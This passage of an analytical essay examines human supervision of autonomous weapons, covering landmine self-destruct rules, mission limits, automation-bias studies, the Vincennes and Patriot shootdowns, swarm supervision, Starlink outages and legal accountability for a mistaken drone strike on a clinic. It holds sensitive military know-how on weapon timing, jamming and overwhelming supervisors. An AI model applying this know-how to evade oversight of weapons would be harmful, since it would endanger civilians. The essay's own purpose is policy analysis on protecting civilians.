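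The convention is weaker on mines that stay anchored. States promise only to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time and, if they stop watching a danger zone, to announce it once military needs permit. The convention applies only if every party to the war has joined it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907, and it does not cover modern mines that react to a ship without touching it. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention has influenced customary law.

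The second precedent is Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the same treaty under which states are discussing autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996* lists 106 parties. It covers mines on land, including those that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. The Technical Annex to *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) sets two limits for scattered anti-personnel mines:

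- No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- No more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

Of 1,000 mines, up to 100 may fail to self-destruct in the first month, but only one may still be working after four months. The protocol therefore requires a backup that disables the mine by irreversibly using up an essential part, such as a battery. If 100 mines fail to self-destruct, the backup must disable at least 99 of them.

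A battery that runs down makes the mine harmless without any command, much as the expiry of a permission signal disables a weapon that depends on it. Designers could give a drone's fuze the same property by making it depend on a power source that runs out soon after the planned end of the mission. But the protocol's limits come too late to protect a farmer who steps on a scattered mine in the first week. They are also standards for design and construction, so they don't guarantee how the mines will perform in use.

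For hand-laid anti-personnel mines, the protocol allows supervision instead of self-destruct and backup mechanisms. An army must mark and fence the minefield, have soldiers monitor it, and clear the mines before leaving. It is excused from these duties if enemy action forces it out of the area and makes them impossible, but then nobody is left to warn civilians. The British weapons campaign group Article 36 notes that marking and monitoring have failed in practice for this reason. An enemy can similarly remove a drone's supervisor by jamming its link. The self-destruct mechanism in a scattered mine does not depend on who controls the area.

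The protocol is less strict about scattered mines that target vehicles, which are closer to most of the autonomous weapons discussed so far. It requires these mines to self-destruct or neutralise themselves, and to have a backup, only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no limits on failure rates. Many states later decided that such safeguards were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in the Ottawa Treaty of 1997.

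The protocol could apply directly to some drones. It defines a mine as a munition placed on or near the ground and designed to explode when a person or vehicle comes close to it or touches it. A drone that lands after losing its link and waits to explode when a lorry passes arguably fits that definition.

### Limits set before launch

Other safeguards are already in place when the link fails. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) recommend limits on the types of target, the area and the duration, together with a fail-safe that stops, recalls or destroys the weapon if it strays outside them or malfunctions. They see jamming as a reason to rely more heavily on such limits. Article 36 adds a limit on the number of attacks, since each attack is another chance to strike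 the wrong thing.

An example with invented figures shows how much these limits can achieve. Suppose a drone carries several small missiles, and its software mistakes one in every 500 civilian vehicles it passes for a military one. One mission searches a town for six hours, while another searches for half an hour along a road that almost all civilians have left.

| | Town | Almost empty road |
|---|---|---|
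| Duration | 6 hours | 30 minutes |
| Civilian vehicles passed per hour | 200 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles passed in total | 1,200 | 5 |
| Mistaken attacks if nobody intervenes | 2.4 | 0.01 |
| Mistaken attacks with a supervisor who stops 57 per cent | 1.03 | 0.004 |

With the success rate from the earlier calculation, the supervisor cuts the number of mistaken attacks by a factor of 2.3. Shortening the mission cuts it by a factor of 12, and moving the mission to the emptier road cuts it by a factor of 20. The short mission without supervision would result in about one mistaken attack per 100 flights, compared with about one per flight for the long mission even with the supervisor.

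Limiting the types of target would reduce the number further. Software with a target profile that covers only tanks has to make a much worse mistake to select a bus than software with a profile that covers anything with a warm engine. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a weapon used only against objects might not need human supervision in some narrow circumstances, where the other limits make its users sufficiently certain that it puts no protected people or objects at risk. They think that in most foreseeable cases an army would need to combine limits on the weapon, control of the surroundings and human supervision.

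### When a bus enters the area

The figure of one mistake in 100 flights assumes that the road stays almost empty. Article 36 points out that a target profile based on engine heat covers civilian vehicles too, so the chance of hitting a military one depends on how many civilian ones are nearby. Suppose the drone may attack once, against anything with the heat pattern of a large vehicle engine, and the only such vehicle in the area is an army lorry. If a bus then arrives and the drone is equally likely to find either vehicle first, it has a 50 per cent chance of attacking the bus.

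The limits set before launch don't change when the bus arrives. At 50 kilometres an hour, the bus crosses a 5-kilometre area in six minutes, so it could arrive and leave well before the half-hour is over. The limit of one attack doesn't help if that attack is on the bus. A stricter target profile would help, unless the bus pulls up beside a tank the drone has correctly identified.

An army can try to keep buses out with roadblocks and warnings. This is easier around a base than on a road behind enemy lines, where it controls neither the traffic nor the checkpoints. Even in an evacuated area, residents may come back for their belongings, and an ambulance may arrive because of the first strike. A limit of one attack would at least protect the ambulance crew from a second strike by the same drone.

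Software could also carry a list of things not to attack. Boulanin and colleagues suggest marking schools and hospitals on the weapon's map before launch. This makes sense for buildings because they don't move, but it is harder to do for vehicles. Article 36 warns that if a weapon spares only the ambulances it can recognise, civilians have to make themselves recognisable, even though the law presumes that many objects are civilian when there is doubt. Article 36 also suggests that commanders should not count on such a function when estimating harm to civilians.

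Area limits also depend on the weapon's navigation being accurate. If an enemy interferes with satellite navigation, a drone may search the next village while its navigation system shows it over the empty road. A timer doesn't have this weakness, but it can't end the search early. If an observer sees the bus turn onto the road ten minutes into the flight, the drone may keep searching for another 20 minutes unless a warning can reach it or its permission expires first.

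## Will the supervisor notice the error, with one weapon or with many?

A supervisor will call off the drone's attack only if they see the bus and realise what it means. The earlier calculation assumed that a supervisor notices four errors in five. Experiments suggest that the real proportion depends on how reliable the software has seemed so far and on how much else the supervisor has to watch.

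### Believing the label

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A supervisor watching a drone dive at a tractor could make either error, by believing the label "armoured vehicle" or by not intervening because no alarm sounded.

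The bias can be very strong. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people watched simple gauges while doing a tracking task. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed wrong instructions from the computer, even though they could have checked other evidence that contradicted the instructions.

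Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also worked on the controls for a new version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. The US Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike and wanted a controller to be able to redirect them in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested how much the computer should help the controller choose a missile for a newly discovered target. They gave 64 undergraduates a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student chose a missile twice, once from the data alone and once with symbols that ranked the computer's three candidates. For half of the students, the computer recommended the wrong missile because it could not take a piece of intelligence into account.

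The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, whether or not it was correct, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024, so a difference this large would appear by chance in about one experiment in 40). Cummings and Guerlain responded by removing the ranking from their next prototype. The software still excluded missiles that could not reach the target, but the controller had to choose among the rest unaided.

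Sharkey cites Cummings's Tomahawk research as evidence against level 3 control, in which a person approves a target that the software has selected. The experiment with Guerlain supports a narrower conclusion, that a wrong recommendation can mislead people who have the correct information in front of them. Its students chose from a ranked list, which is closer to Sharkey's level 2, and the experiment compared the list with no advice. They were also choosing a missile rather than a target, and nothing would have happened unless they acted. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often a supervisor with a veto would fail to notice that a target was a tractor.

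More recent results are more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then saw advice, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young people with a university background from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

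In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed the AI's wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The raw figures are 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but they appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct.

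Both groups also "rejected" correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as a sign of aversion to algorithms. This figure probably overstates the participants' distrust of the AI, because it seems to include those whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about four-ninths of them, so one would expect roughly 524 rounds with advice, close to the 516 the paper counts.

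Training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment can't isolate its effect, because the cadets also knew more about AI and the two groups took the test three years apart. The procedure probably helped both groups, because they had to answer before they saw any advice. A supervisor of an autonomous weapon normally sees the software's choice first. An army could copy the experiment by showing the supervisor the picture without a label, asking what it shows, and raising an alert if the answer differs from the software's. This would use up part of the abort window, so it suits a slow drone better than a fast missile.

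### Long watches and rare errors

Attention also declines with time. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals on long watches. He asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial in one-second steps, and to report the occasional double step. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

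Mackworth's volunteers had a double step to find every couple of minutes, but a weapon's supervisor may see errors much less often. If the weapon's software chooses the wrong target in 5 of every 1,000 attacks, a supervisor who watches ten attacks per shift will see one error every 20 shifts on average, and may finish a tour of duty having seen only two or three. Exercises with deliberate errors could give supervisors more practice, although people may be more alert in an exercise than on an ordinary shift.

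Better software makes this problem worse. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In a simulated process-control task, researchers let people get used to a perfect aid and then made it either disappear or give a wrong answer. The wrong answer reduced their accuracy much more. When an aid disappears, people know they have to work out the answer themselves.

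*Automation* describes an experiment in which people responded correctly to 83.68 per cent of events without an automated aid and to 88.67 per cent with one. The aid improved their performance, but only to about the level of the aid itself, which was right about 88 per cent of the time. A supervisor is supposed to catch the machine's errors, and one who is right only as often as the machine may be catching very few of them.

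Monitoring can also weaken situational awareness, the knowledge of what is happening around the weapon and what is likely to happen next. Someone flying a drone by hand has been following the road for several minutes when the bus appears, but a supervisor who looks up at an alert has to work out where the drone is, what it is attacking and which vehicles were there before, while the drone keeps flying.

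### The airliner over the Gulf

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and believed it was descending towards them, when it was climbing. Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles. He made the decision himself, but he relied on information from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system.

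Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The Secretary of Defense approved its findings in August, with senior officers' changes (Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988).

The inquiry mostly blamed people. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that it found little fault with Aegis. Time's *blaming men not machines*, relying on leaks before the inquiry was published, reported that sailors had misread the radar data and passed faulty information to the captain. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* adds that the crew were under severe stress and that the inquiry faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain.

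Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. The press reports support a weaker claim, that the radar data were sound and people misread them.

The display made the misreading easier. Cummings notes that it did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. To find out whether the Airbus was climbing, an operator had to remember or write down one reading and subtract it from a later one during a battle. The radar and the software worked, but the screen, if it counts as part of "the machine", left out the fact that the crew most needed. The Pentagon seems to have recognised this, because it announced changes to the devices that display approaching targets, as well as psychological testing for their operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

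The case is sometimes used to argue for trusting machines more, since the people involved made a fatal mistake despite having accurate data. For remote overwatch, it suggests that a supervisor who can only stop attacks cannot cause such a disaster, because someone who mistakes an airliner for a fighter has no way to fire at it. If the supervisor can also approve or redirect attacks, they can add their own errors to the software's.

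### Ten seconds to veto

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In automatic mode, the crew is on the loop, meaning the system fires unless they stop it.

Cummings's account draws on a 2003 report by the Army command responsible for the missiles. The displays were confusing and often incorrect. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and they admitted they lacked training in a very complex system. The machine presented wrong information and acted on it, and the crew failed to stop the attack, but the Army had decided how to train the operators and use the system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis as an example of bias that arises from an organisation's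 policies and procedures.

The supervisor in the earlier drone example needed 8 seconds to notice an error and decide, which would have left a Patriot operator 2 of the ten seconds available. But that supervisor could see the tractor. An operator whose display is wrong has to find another source, perhaps by asking a different unit whether friendly aircraft are nearby, and ten seconds is hardly enough time to ask. People on the Vincennes misread correct data, whereas the Patriot crews could veto a machine that was wrong but had little information to show that it was.

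### Does a short veto leave room for doubt?

Sharkey uses the Patriot shootdowns to argue against level 4 control, in which software selects and attacks targets unless a supervisor overrides it. The argument starts from a distinction in psychology between fast, automatic reasoning, which people use to ride a bicycle, and slow, deliberate reasoning:

1. Judging whether a target is lawful takes deliberate reasoning, because the evidence is often ambiguous.
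2. Deliberate reasoning needs time and attention, and stress or a deadline easily disrupts it.
3. A short veto period therefore leaves the supervisor with automatic reasoning.
4. Automatic reasoning suppresses doubt, favours whatever answer it is offered and ignores evidence that is missing.
5. So the supervisor will tend to let the attack go ahead when the target is doubtful, although the law is meant to protect civilians in exactly those cases.

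Sharkey illustrates the fourth step with people loading rakes onto a truck. A supervisor who half expects to see fighters may mistake the rakes for rifles. A supervisor who sees a man firing a gun may take him for a combatant, when a look at the wider area would show that he is shooting at a wolf threatening his goats.

The third step is the most open to challenge, because how much a person can do in a few seconds depends on the task. West Point cadets had 10 seconds or less to identify an aircraft, and they still rejected more than nine in ten of the AI's wrong suggestions in the easier rounds. But they were comparing clear shapes with a printed guide, and a supervisor on a real battlefield has no such guide for recognizing a farmer. The step also fails if the veto period is long, because a supervisor whose drone circles for half a minute has time to look for the goats.

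Sharkey has another argument that applies however much time the supervisor has. Under level 4 control, the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing, so unresolved doubt leads to an attack. Under the presumption that a house or a school is civilian, doubt should instead prevent one. This argument seems stronger than the one from psychology, at least for objects that the presumption covers. It supports requiring the supervisor to approve each target, which would be level 3 control, but Sharkey also rejects level 3 because of automation bias.

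The obvious reply is that a crew defending a ship or base may not fire in time if it has to approve each shot and several missiles come at once. An anti-ship missile that flies at 250 metres per second and comes over the horizon 20 kilometres away arrives in 80 seconds, and one three times as fast arrives in less than 27. The choice may then be between a rushed veto and no defence at all. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept level 4 control for such defences on roughly these grounds.

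The reply is convincing where almost anything flying at the ship that fast must be a missile. But Patriot also defended against fast targets, and it shot down two friendly aircraft. So the exception depends on what else is in the sky as well as on how little time there is. It doesn't justify a rushed veto over a drone hunting parked lorries, because the army itself chose that deadline.

### Why most aborts will look like mistakes

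Even an alert supervisor will probably stop more correct attacks than mistaken ones. Suppose a weapon starts 1,000 attacks, 5 of them on the wrong target. If the supervisor catches 80 per cent of the errors but also stops 5 per cent of the correct attacks because they look suspicious, the supervisor will stop 4 mistaken attacks and about 50 correct ones.

- Of the 5 mistaken attacks, the supervisor stops 4.
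- Of the 995 correct attacks, the supervisor stops about 50.
- So only 4 of about 54 aborts, or 7 per cent, are justified.

The proportion is low because there are so many more correct attacks to be wrong about. If *p* is the share of attacks that are mistaken, *c* the share of mistaken attacks that the supervisor catches and *f* the share of correct attacks that the supervisor stops, the proportion of justified aborts is:

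*pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same supervisor looks very different with better or worse software:

| Mistaken attacks per 1,000 | Mistaken attacks stopped | Correct attacks stopped | Justified aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 1.6% |

A commander who reviews the record for the middle row will see that about 12 of every 13 aborts stopped a lawful attack, and may well tell the supervisor to be more careful. Even without a reprimand, the supervisor will learn that suspicions usually prove groundless. Suppose the supervisor then stops only 1 per cent of correct attacks but catches only half of the errors. The record looks much better, because the proportion of justified aborts rises from 7 to 20 per cent, but the number of mistaken attacks that go ahead rises from 1 to 2.5.

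The supervisor may not even get credit for justified aborts. If a missile hits a civilian bus, the wreckage shows that the attack was a mistake, but if the supervisor aborts the attack, the bus drives away and people may never find out whether it was carrying soldiers.

Whether sparing four civilian objects justifies losing 50 lawful attacks depends largely on whether the army can make those attacks later. It can lose fewer of them by suspending attacks, where possible, instead of cancelling them. Suppose the weapon circles after each of the 54 aborts while a second, equally accurate person checks the target. That person confirms 3.2 of the 4 justified aborts but only about 2.5 of the 50 unjustified ones. More than half of the attacks that remain stopped were then aimed at civilian objects, and the other lawful attacks are only delayed. The calculation assumes that the two people's errors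 are independent, which would be optimistic if both looked at the same blurred picture.

Having to answer for decisions can make people more careful. Cummings cites a flight simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both commission and omission. But the effect could easily be the opposite if an army asks supervisors to explain every abort and never an attack they let through.

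### How many weapons can one person watch?

Researchers who study teams of robots estimate how many a single person can handle with a simple formula called fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can safely go without attention, and interaction time is how long each round of attention takes. If a weapon can search for 60 seconds between checks and each check takes 15 seconds, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1, or five weapons. While one weapon searches unattended, the supervisor can check the other four before returning to it.

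Five is a maximum because the formula leaves out the time spent switching between weapons. If the supervisor needs 5 seconds to remember what each weapon was doing, a check effectively takes 20 seconds and the fan-out falls to four.

The formula also assumes that the weapons need attention one at a time. Suppose ten drones are all 20 seconds from impact and each check takes 10 seconds. The supervisor can check only two targets, and the other eight drones strike unchecked. Only the first check could prevent a mistaken strike, because the second ends at the moment of impact and the drone in the earlier example could not turn away in its last 3.75 seconds.

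If one of the ten drones has chosen a bus and the supervisor cannot tell which to check first, the chance of picking that drone is 10 per cent. If the supervisor then has an 80 per cent chance of noticing the error, he or she saves the bus 8 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when watching a single drone. An average over the whole mission would hide this difference, because the supervisor might have had nothing to do for the previous hour.

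Armies have good reason to attack this way, since drones that arrive together are harder to shoot down. If the ten drones arrived 10 seconds apart, one person could check each of them, but the last would arrive a minute and a half after the first, and the defenders would be ready for it. Ten supervisors could check all ten drones, but that would remove much of the saving in personnel that made autonomy attractive.

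A single command that stops the whole group would take only one decision. But to save the bus, the supervisor would have to give up nine other attacks, and might hesitate to do so after seeing one mistake. Still, that mistake is a good reason to stop them all, because drones running the same software and flying through the same smoke are likely to make the same error.

Each drone could instead circle until someone has checked its target. Ten checks take 100 seconds, so the last drone would fly a little over three of the 31-second circles in the earlier example. Every target would be checked, but each drone would be waiting for permission, which would put the supervisor in the loop.

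### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET to develop swarms of 250 or more robots that small infantry units could use in towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the programme's final exercise and concludes that one person can.

The exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an American army base. The team's swarms included up to 139 drones, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles, though not always at the same time. The commander sat in a room without a view of the robots and saw a model of the town through a virtual-reality headset. Most orders were for a task, such as surveying the outside of a building, and the software chose the robots and planned their routes.

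Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, as well as the noise in the room. An algorithm used these readings to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds, on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3 per cent) reached that level, equivalent to roughly half an hour in 17 hours of work.

The overload came in bursts. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the team launched as many of its 91 robots as it could at once. During the first 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload. The highest estimate came when the commander was trying to find out which robots were still blocked over the launch area, and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been put out of action. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, more than ten times as long as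 the drone's 20-second approach in the earlier example. It came while the commander was working out how many robots were still active and how many needed new batteries. Rebuilding situational awareness seems to have been among the most demanding parts of the job.

The trial provides little evidence on whether a commander would catch a mistaken attack. Printed tags, similar to large barcodes, stood in for enemy fighters, civilians and explosives. DARPA had chosen them because the robots' cameras could read them easily. The commander never had to decide whether an armoured vehicle was really a tractor. Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload because an eye tracker did not fit with the headset, so they used an average from an existing model. Visual workload would probably be the main problem for a supervisor who has to examine ten video pictures.

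Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Other team members acted as safety spotters and changed the batteries. The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* quotes Julie Adams, commenting on delivery drones, as saying that the work is not "a final solution" but a first step towards more data. The results are good evidence that one trained person can direct a hundred robots. That person sets tasks for groups and leaves the individual robots to the software, but a supervisor has to check targets one at a time.

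### Weapons that ask for help

If one person can't check every target, the weapons could alert the supervisor only to the riskiest ones. This would work only if the software assessed risk well, and Sparrow and Lucas doubt that it can.

The earlier figures show how much this matters. Suppose the weapons again make 1,000 attacks, 5 of them mistaken, and refer the 50 riskiest to a supervisor who catches 80 per cent of the errors among them.

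- If the software judges risk well and 4 of the 5 mistakes are among the 50, the supervisor stops 3.2 of them. That is nearly as many as by checking all 1,000, for a twentieth of the work.
- If the software's estimates are worthless, the 50 contain only a quarter of a mistake on average, and the supervisor stops 0.2. Nearly all the errors go ahead without anyone seeing them.

Some signs of risk don't depend on identifying the target, so they could help even when the software gives a wrong label a high confidence score. A drone can measure how much smoke is in the picture, detect a mismatch between its heat sensor and its camera, or calculate how far the target is from the nearest house on its map. An army could require the drone to refer any target within 200 metres of a building to the supervisor. That rule would protect a tractor in a farmyard however the software labelled it, but not a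 tractor in the middle of a large field. In a town, almost every target would be referred to the supervisor, who would be as busy as before.

Calls for help may also make the supervisor less watchful the rest of the time. A person who expects the weapon to report doubtful targets has reason to take silence as a sign that all is well, which is how errors of omission arise. The calls will also come in clusters. If smoke drifts across a road where ten drones are about to attack, all ten may send calls within the same few seconds, and the supervisor will again have time to answer only one or two.

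## Who holds the switch, and who answers when it is not used?

When ten drones need a supervisor's attention at once and the only supervisor can attend to two, an obvious remedy is to let more people send the stop command. These could include people who did not launch the weapons, or even members of another army. Their usefulness depends on whether they can see the target, are allowed to stop the attack, and have any reason to.

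### Five candidates

| Holder | Information | Authority to stop | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator who launched the weapon | The live picture and the flight so far | Immediate, if standing orders allow it | Wants the mission to succeed |
| A separate safety officer | The same picture, if the army shares it | Immediate, but limited to stopping | Gains nothing from a hit, and may stop too much |
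| The commander | The wider plan and reports from other units, but seldom the live picture | Full | Has to achieve the mission and answer for the dead |
| An ally | Its own intelligence | Depends on an agreement, or on who owns the equipment | Its own foreign policy and reputation |
| The supplier | Where its equipment is, but rarely what the weapon is aiming at | None in the chain of command, but often the technical power | Its business, its owner's opinions and its government's wishes |

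The operator usually has the best view of the target but is the least inclined to doubt what it shows. Someone who has just launched a weapon at a supposed command post expects to see a command post, and the Air Force's review of the Kabul strike listed confirmation bias among its causes. A safety officer who took no part in the launch is less primed to see one, which is one reason test ranges keep the two jobs separate. But the officer needs both to see the target and to have a direct link to the weapon. In Kabul, the CIA's observers could reportedly see the target but had no such link.

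A commander is best placed to weigh civilian harm against the advantage of a whole operation, but rarely watches an individual weapon in flight. Allies normally use their veto before launch. In coalition air campaigns, governments have often kept a "red card", the right to withdraw their own aircraft from a target. To stop another country's weapon in flight, an ally would need access to the weapon's control link, which few armies would grant.

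Two people who each have a switch will catch more errors than one, but they will also stop more lawful attacks. The supervisor in the earlier calculation caught 80 per cent of mistaken attacks and wrongly stopped 5 per cent of correct ones. Suppose a safety officer does equally well and judges independently, and either of them can stop an attack. In 1,000 attacks with 5 mistakes, the two would stop on average 4.8 mistaken attacks instead of 4, and 97 correct ones instead of 50. The second switch is most useful when its holder has a different source of information, such as another drone's camera.

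### Permission to stop without asking

Armies have good reasons to reserve the decision to attack for senior people, but requiring their approval to stop an attack makes mistakes more likely. If the supervisor needs a superior's agreement to abort, and each of them independently recognises 80 per cent of mistakes, both will recognise only 64 per cent. Contacting the superior may also use up the time left to abort. The supervisor therefore needs a standing order that permits an abort without asking. If the weapon can wait, a superior can still resume the attack afterwards.

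The order to abort is of little use if supervisors expect to be punished for giving it. Suppose a wrong abort always brings a penalty, such as a reprimand, and a wrongful strike brings one four times as severe, but the army traces only one wrongful strike in four back to the supervisor. The average penalty is then the same for both mistakes. A supervisor who thinks only of their career will abort only if the target is more likely than not to be civilian, so a 40 per cent chance of hitting a clinic would not be enough.

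Supervisors can't have unconditional protection from punishment for aborting attacks, because one who faced no penalty might stop every attack, or might be working for the enemy. A sensible rule would judge each abort by what the supervisor could see at the time and punish only bad faith or gross carelessness. Whether the target turned out to be military is a poor test, because when the software is accurate, most aborts will stop lawful attacks.

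### When the supplier cuts the link

In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops were advancing in the Kherson region when many of their Starlink terminals stopped working. According to Mint's *Russia-Ukraine war*, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage there, and that staff had deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said the outage stopped the encirclement of the town of Beryslav, though Ukraine later retook it.

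Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* attributes the order to Musk's fear of nuclear escalation. SpaceX called the Reuters report "inaccurate" but did not specify any errors, according to UNN's *Musk ordered Starlink to be disabled in Ukraine during the successful counteroffensive*. Daily Asian Age (2025) distinguishes this episode from one near Crimea the same month. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk described the Crimea episode as a shutdown, but Isaacson later said coverage had never been active there and Musk had refused a request to switch it on.

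In February 2026, the same power worked in Ukraine's favour. Russia had been mounting Starlink terminals on attack drones to get past Ukrainian jamming. SpaceX and Ukraine drew up a list of approved terminals and blocked the rest, as Antena 3's *„Întregul sistem de comandă și control al trupelor ruse s-a prăbușit”* reports, citing CNN.

Ukraine lost Starlink service again on the night of 13 October 2026. Serhiy Sternenko, an activist and former adviser to the defence minister, said that military terminals began to drop their connection above 160 kilometres per hour (UA.News' *SpaceX Has Restricted the Operation of Starlink Terminals for the Military*). At 144 kilometres per hour, the drone in the earlier examples would have narrowly kept its link. A presidential adviser said Ukrainian forces had no warning (The New Republic's *Ukraine Loses Starlink Access as Musk Says Zelenskiy Went “Too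 Far”*). The slowdown disrupted defensive and offensive drone missions, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in DNA India's *Elon Musk ordered Starlink slowdown that disrupted Ukraine drone operations*. President Zelenskyy said civilians died because interceptors could no longer shoot down Russian drones as effectively.

Nobody has admitted giving the order to restrict Ukraine's satellite access. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributes the decision to Musk, citing people familiar with the matter. Musk wrote that the US military, and ultimately the president, decide any limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had given no such directive, and President Trump said he would like to find out who was responsible. Ukraine could not tell whether SpaceX or the US government had restricted its access.

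None of these reports describes a supplier stopping a particular attack because the target was civilian. SpaceX could restrict service by area, list of terminals or speed, and each restriction affected every mission that matched it. Cutting the link may also remove the person who could have prevented a mistake. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute told Reuters that operators of sea drones use the antennas to view video and classify targets (RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025)). If the link is cut, the drone's attack continues without supervision unless the drone needs a permission signal.

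Armies can reasonably object that a switch held by an outsider is a vulnerability. The holder may have different aims, give in to threats, take bribes or be hacked. The army can't plan an operation around weapons that somebody else may disable halfway through. This objection is strong against control by the weapons' supplier. It is weaker against control by an ally who can stop only one attack at a time, though a stolen code could still cause a lot of damage, and it hardly applies to a safety officer in the same army.

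The objection also matters for civilians. An army that fears losing a rented link has another reason to buy weapons that work without one, and nobody can call those weapons off.

### Four seconds and a clinic

Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone to find a mobile command post in a town. The software mistakes a clinic with a radio mast and several parked vans for the command post. Smoke blurs the picture. The supervisor, who is also watching three other drones, has four seconds after the alert to abort the attack. The supervisor in the earlier example needed eight seconds to notice and decide. The supervisor here does nothing, and the drone kills six people.

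The supervisor answers for what they did in those four seconds. If they were at the screen and could not make out the building, they have not broken the duty to cancel, which applies only if the error becomes apparent. But if the recording showed that the supervisor had recognised the clinic's red cross, said so aloud and still had time to abort, knowingly letting the attack continue could be a war crime.

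The commander answers for the choices that left the supervisor only four seconds to call off the attack. These include sending the drone into a town, letting it attack through smoke and giving one person four drones to watch. A commander who knew how little time the supervisor would have could not honestly count the supervisor as much of a precaution. The commander should also explain why nobody had marked the clinic on the drone's map.

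The designer is responsible for the timing of the alert, the testing of the software and the accuracy of what it told the army. If the designer warned the army that smoke made the software unreliable, the army is responsible for deciding to use it in smoke. Much of the blame returns to the designer if it hid poor test results, though a contract claim or an ordinary criminal prosecution is more likely than a war-crimes trial.

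The state answers for its armed forces as a whole. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, explain that under the international rules on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organ counts as the state's conduct, whether a person or a machine carried it out. The victims' government would still have to show that the conduct was unlawful, for example because the attackers had neglected feasible precautions. If it did, the attacking state would owe reparation.

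All four may bear some responsibility without anyone being guilty of a crime. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how this accountability gap arises. International criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge for a conviction. The commander can say that nobody could have predicted the software's error, and the engineers can say that they had a limited role and could not test for every battlefield.

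The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a conscientious commander uses such a weapon only where they can establish that its attacks will be permissible, and that a commander who uses it elsewhere is responsible for the harm. She seems right about blame. In the clinic case, the commander's inability to predict what the drone would do was a reason not to send it. But a criminal court requires intent or knowledge, and such carelessness may not amount to either. Amoroso and Tamburrini also deny that compensation from the state can fill the gap, because paying for damage and punishing a criminal serve different purposes.

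### The moral crumple zone

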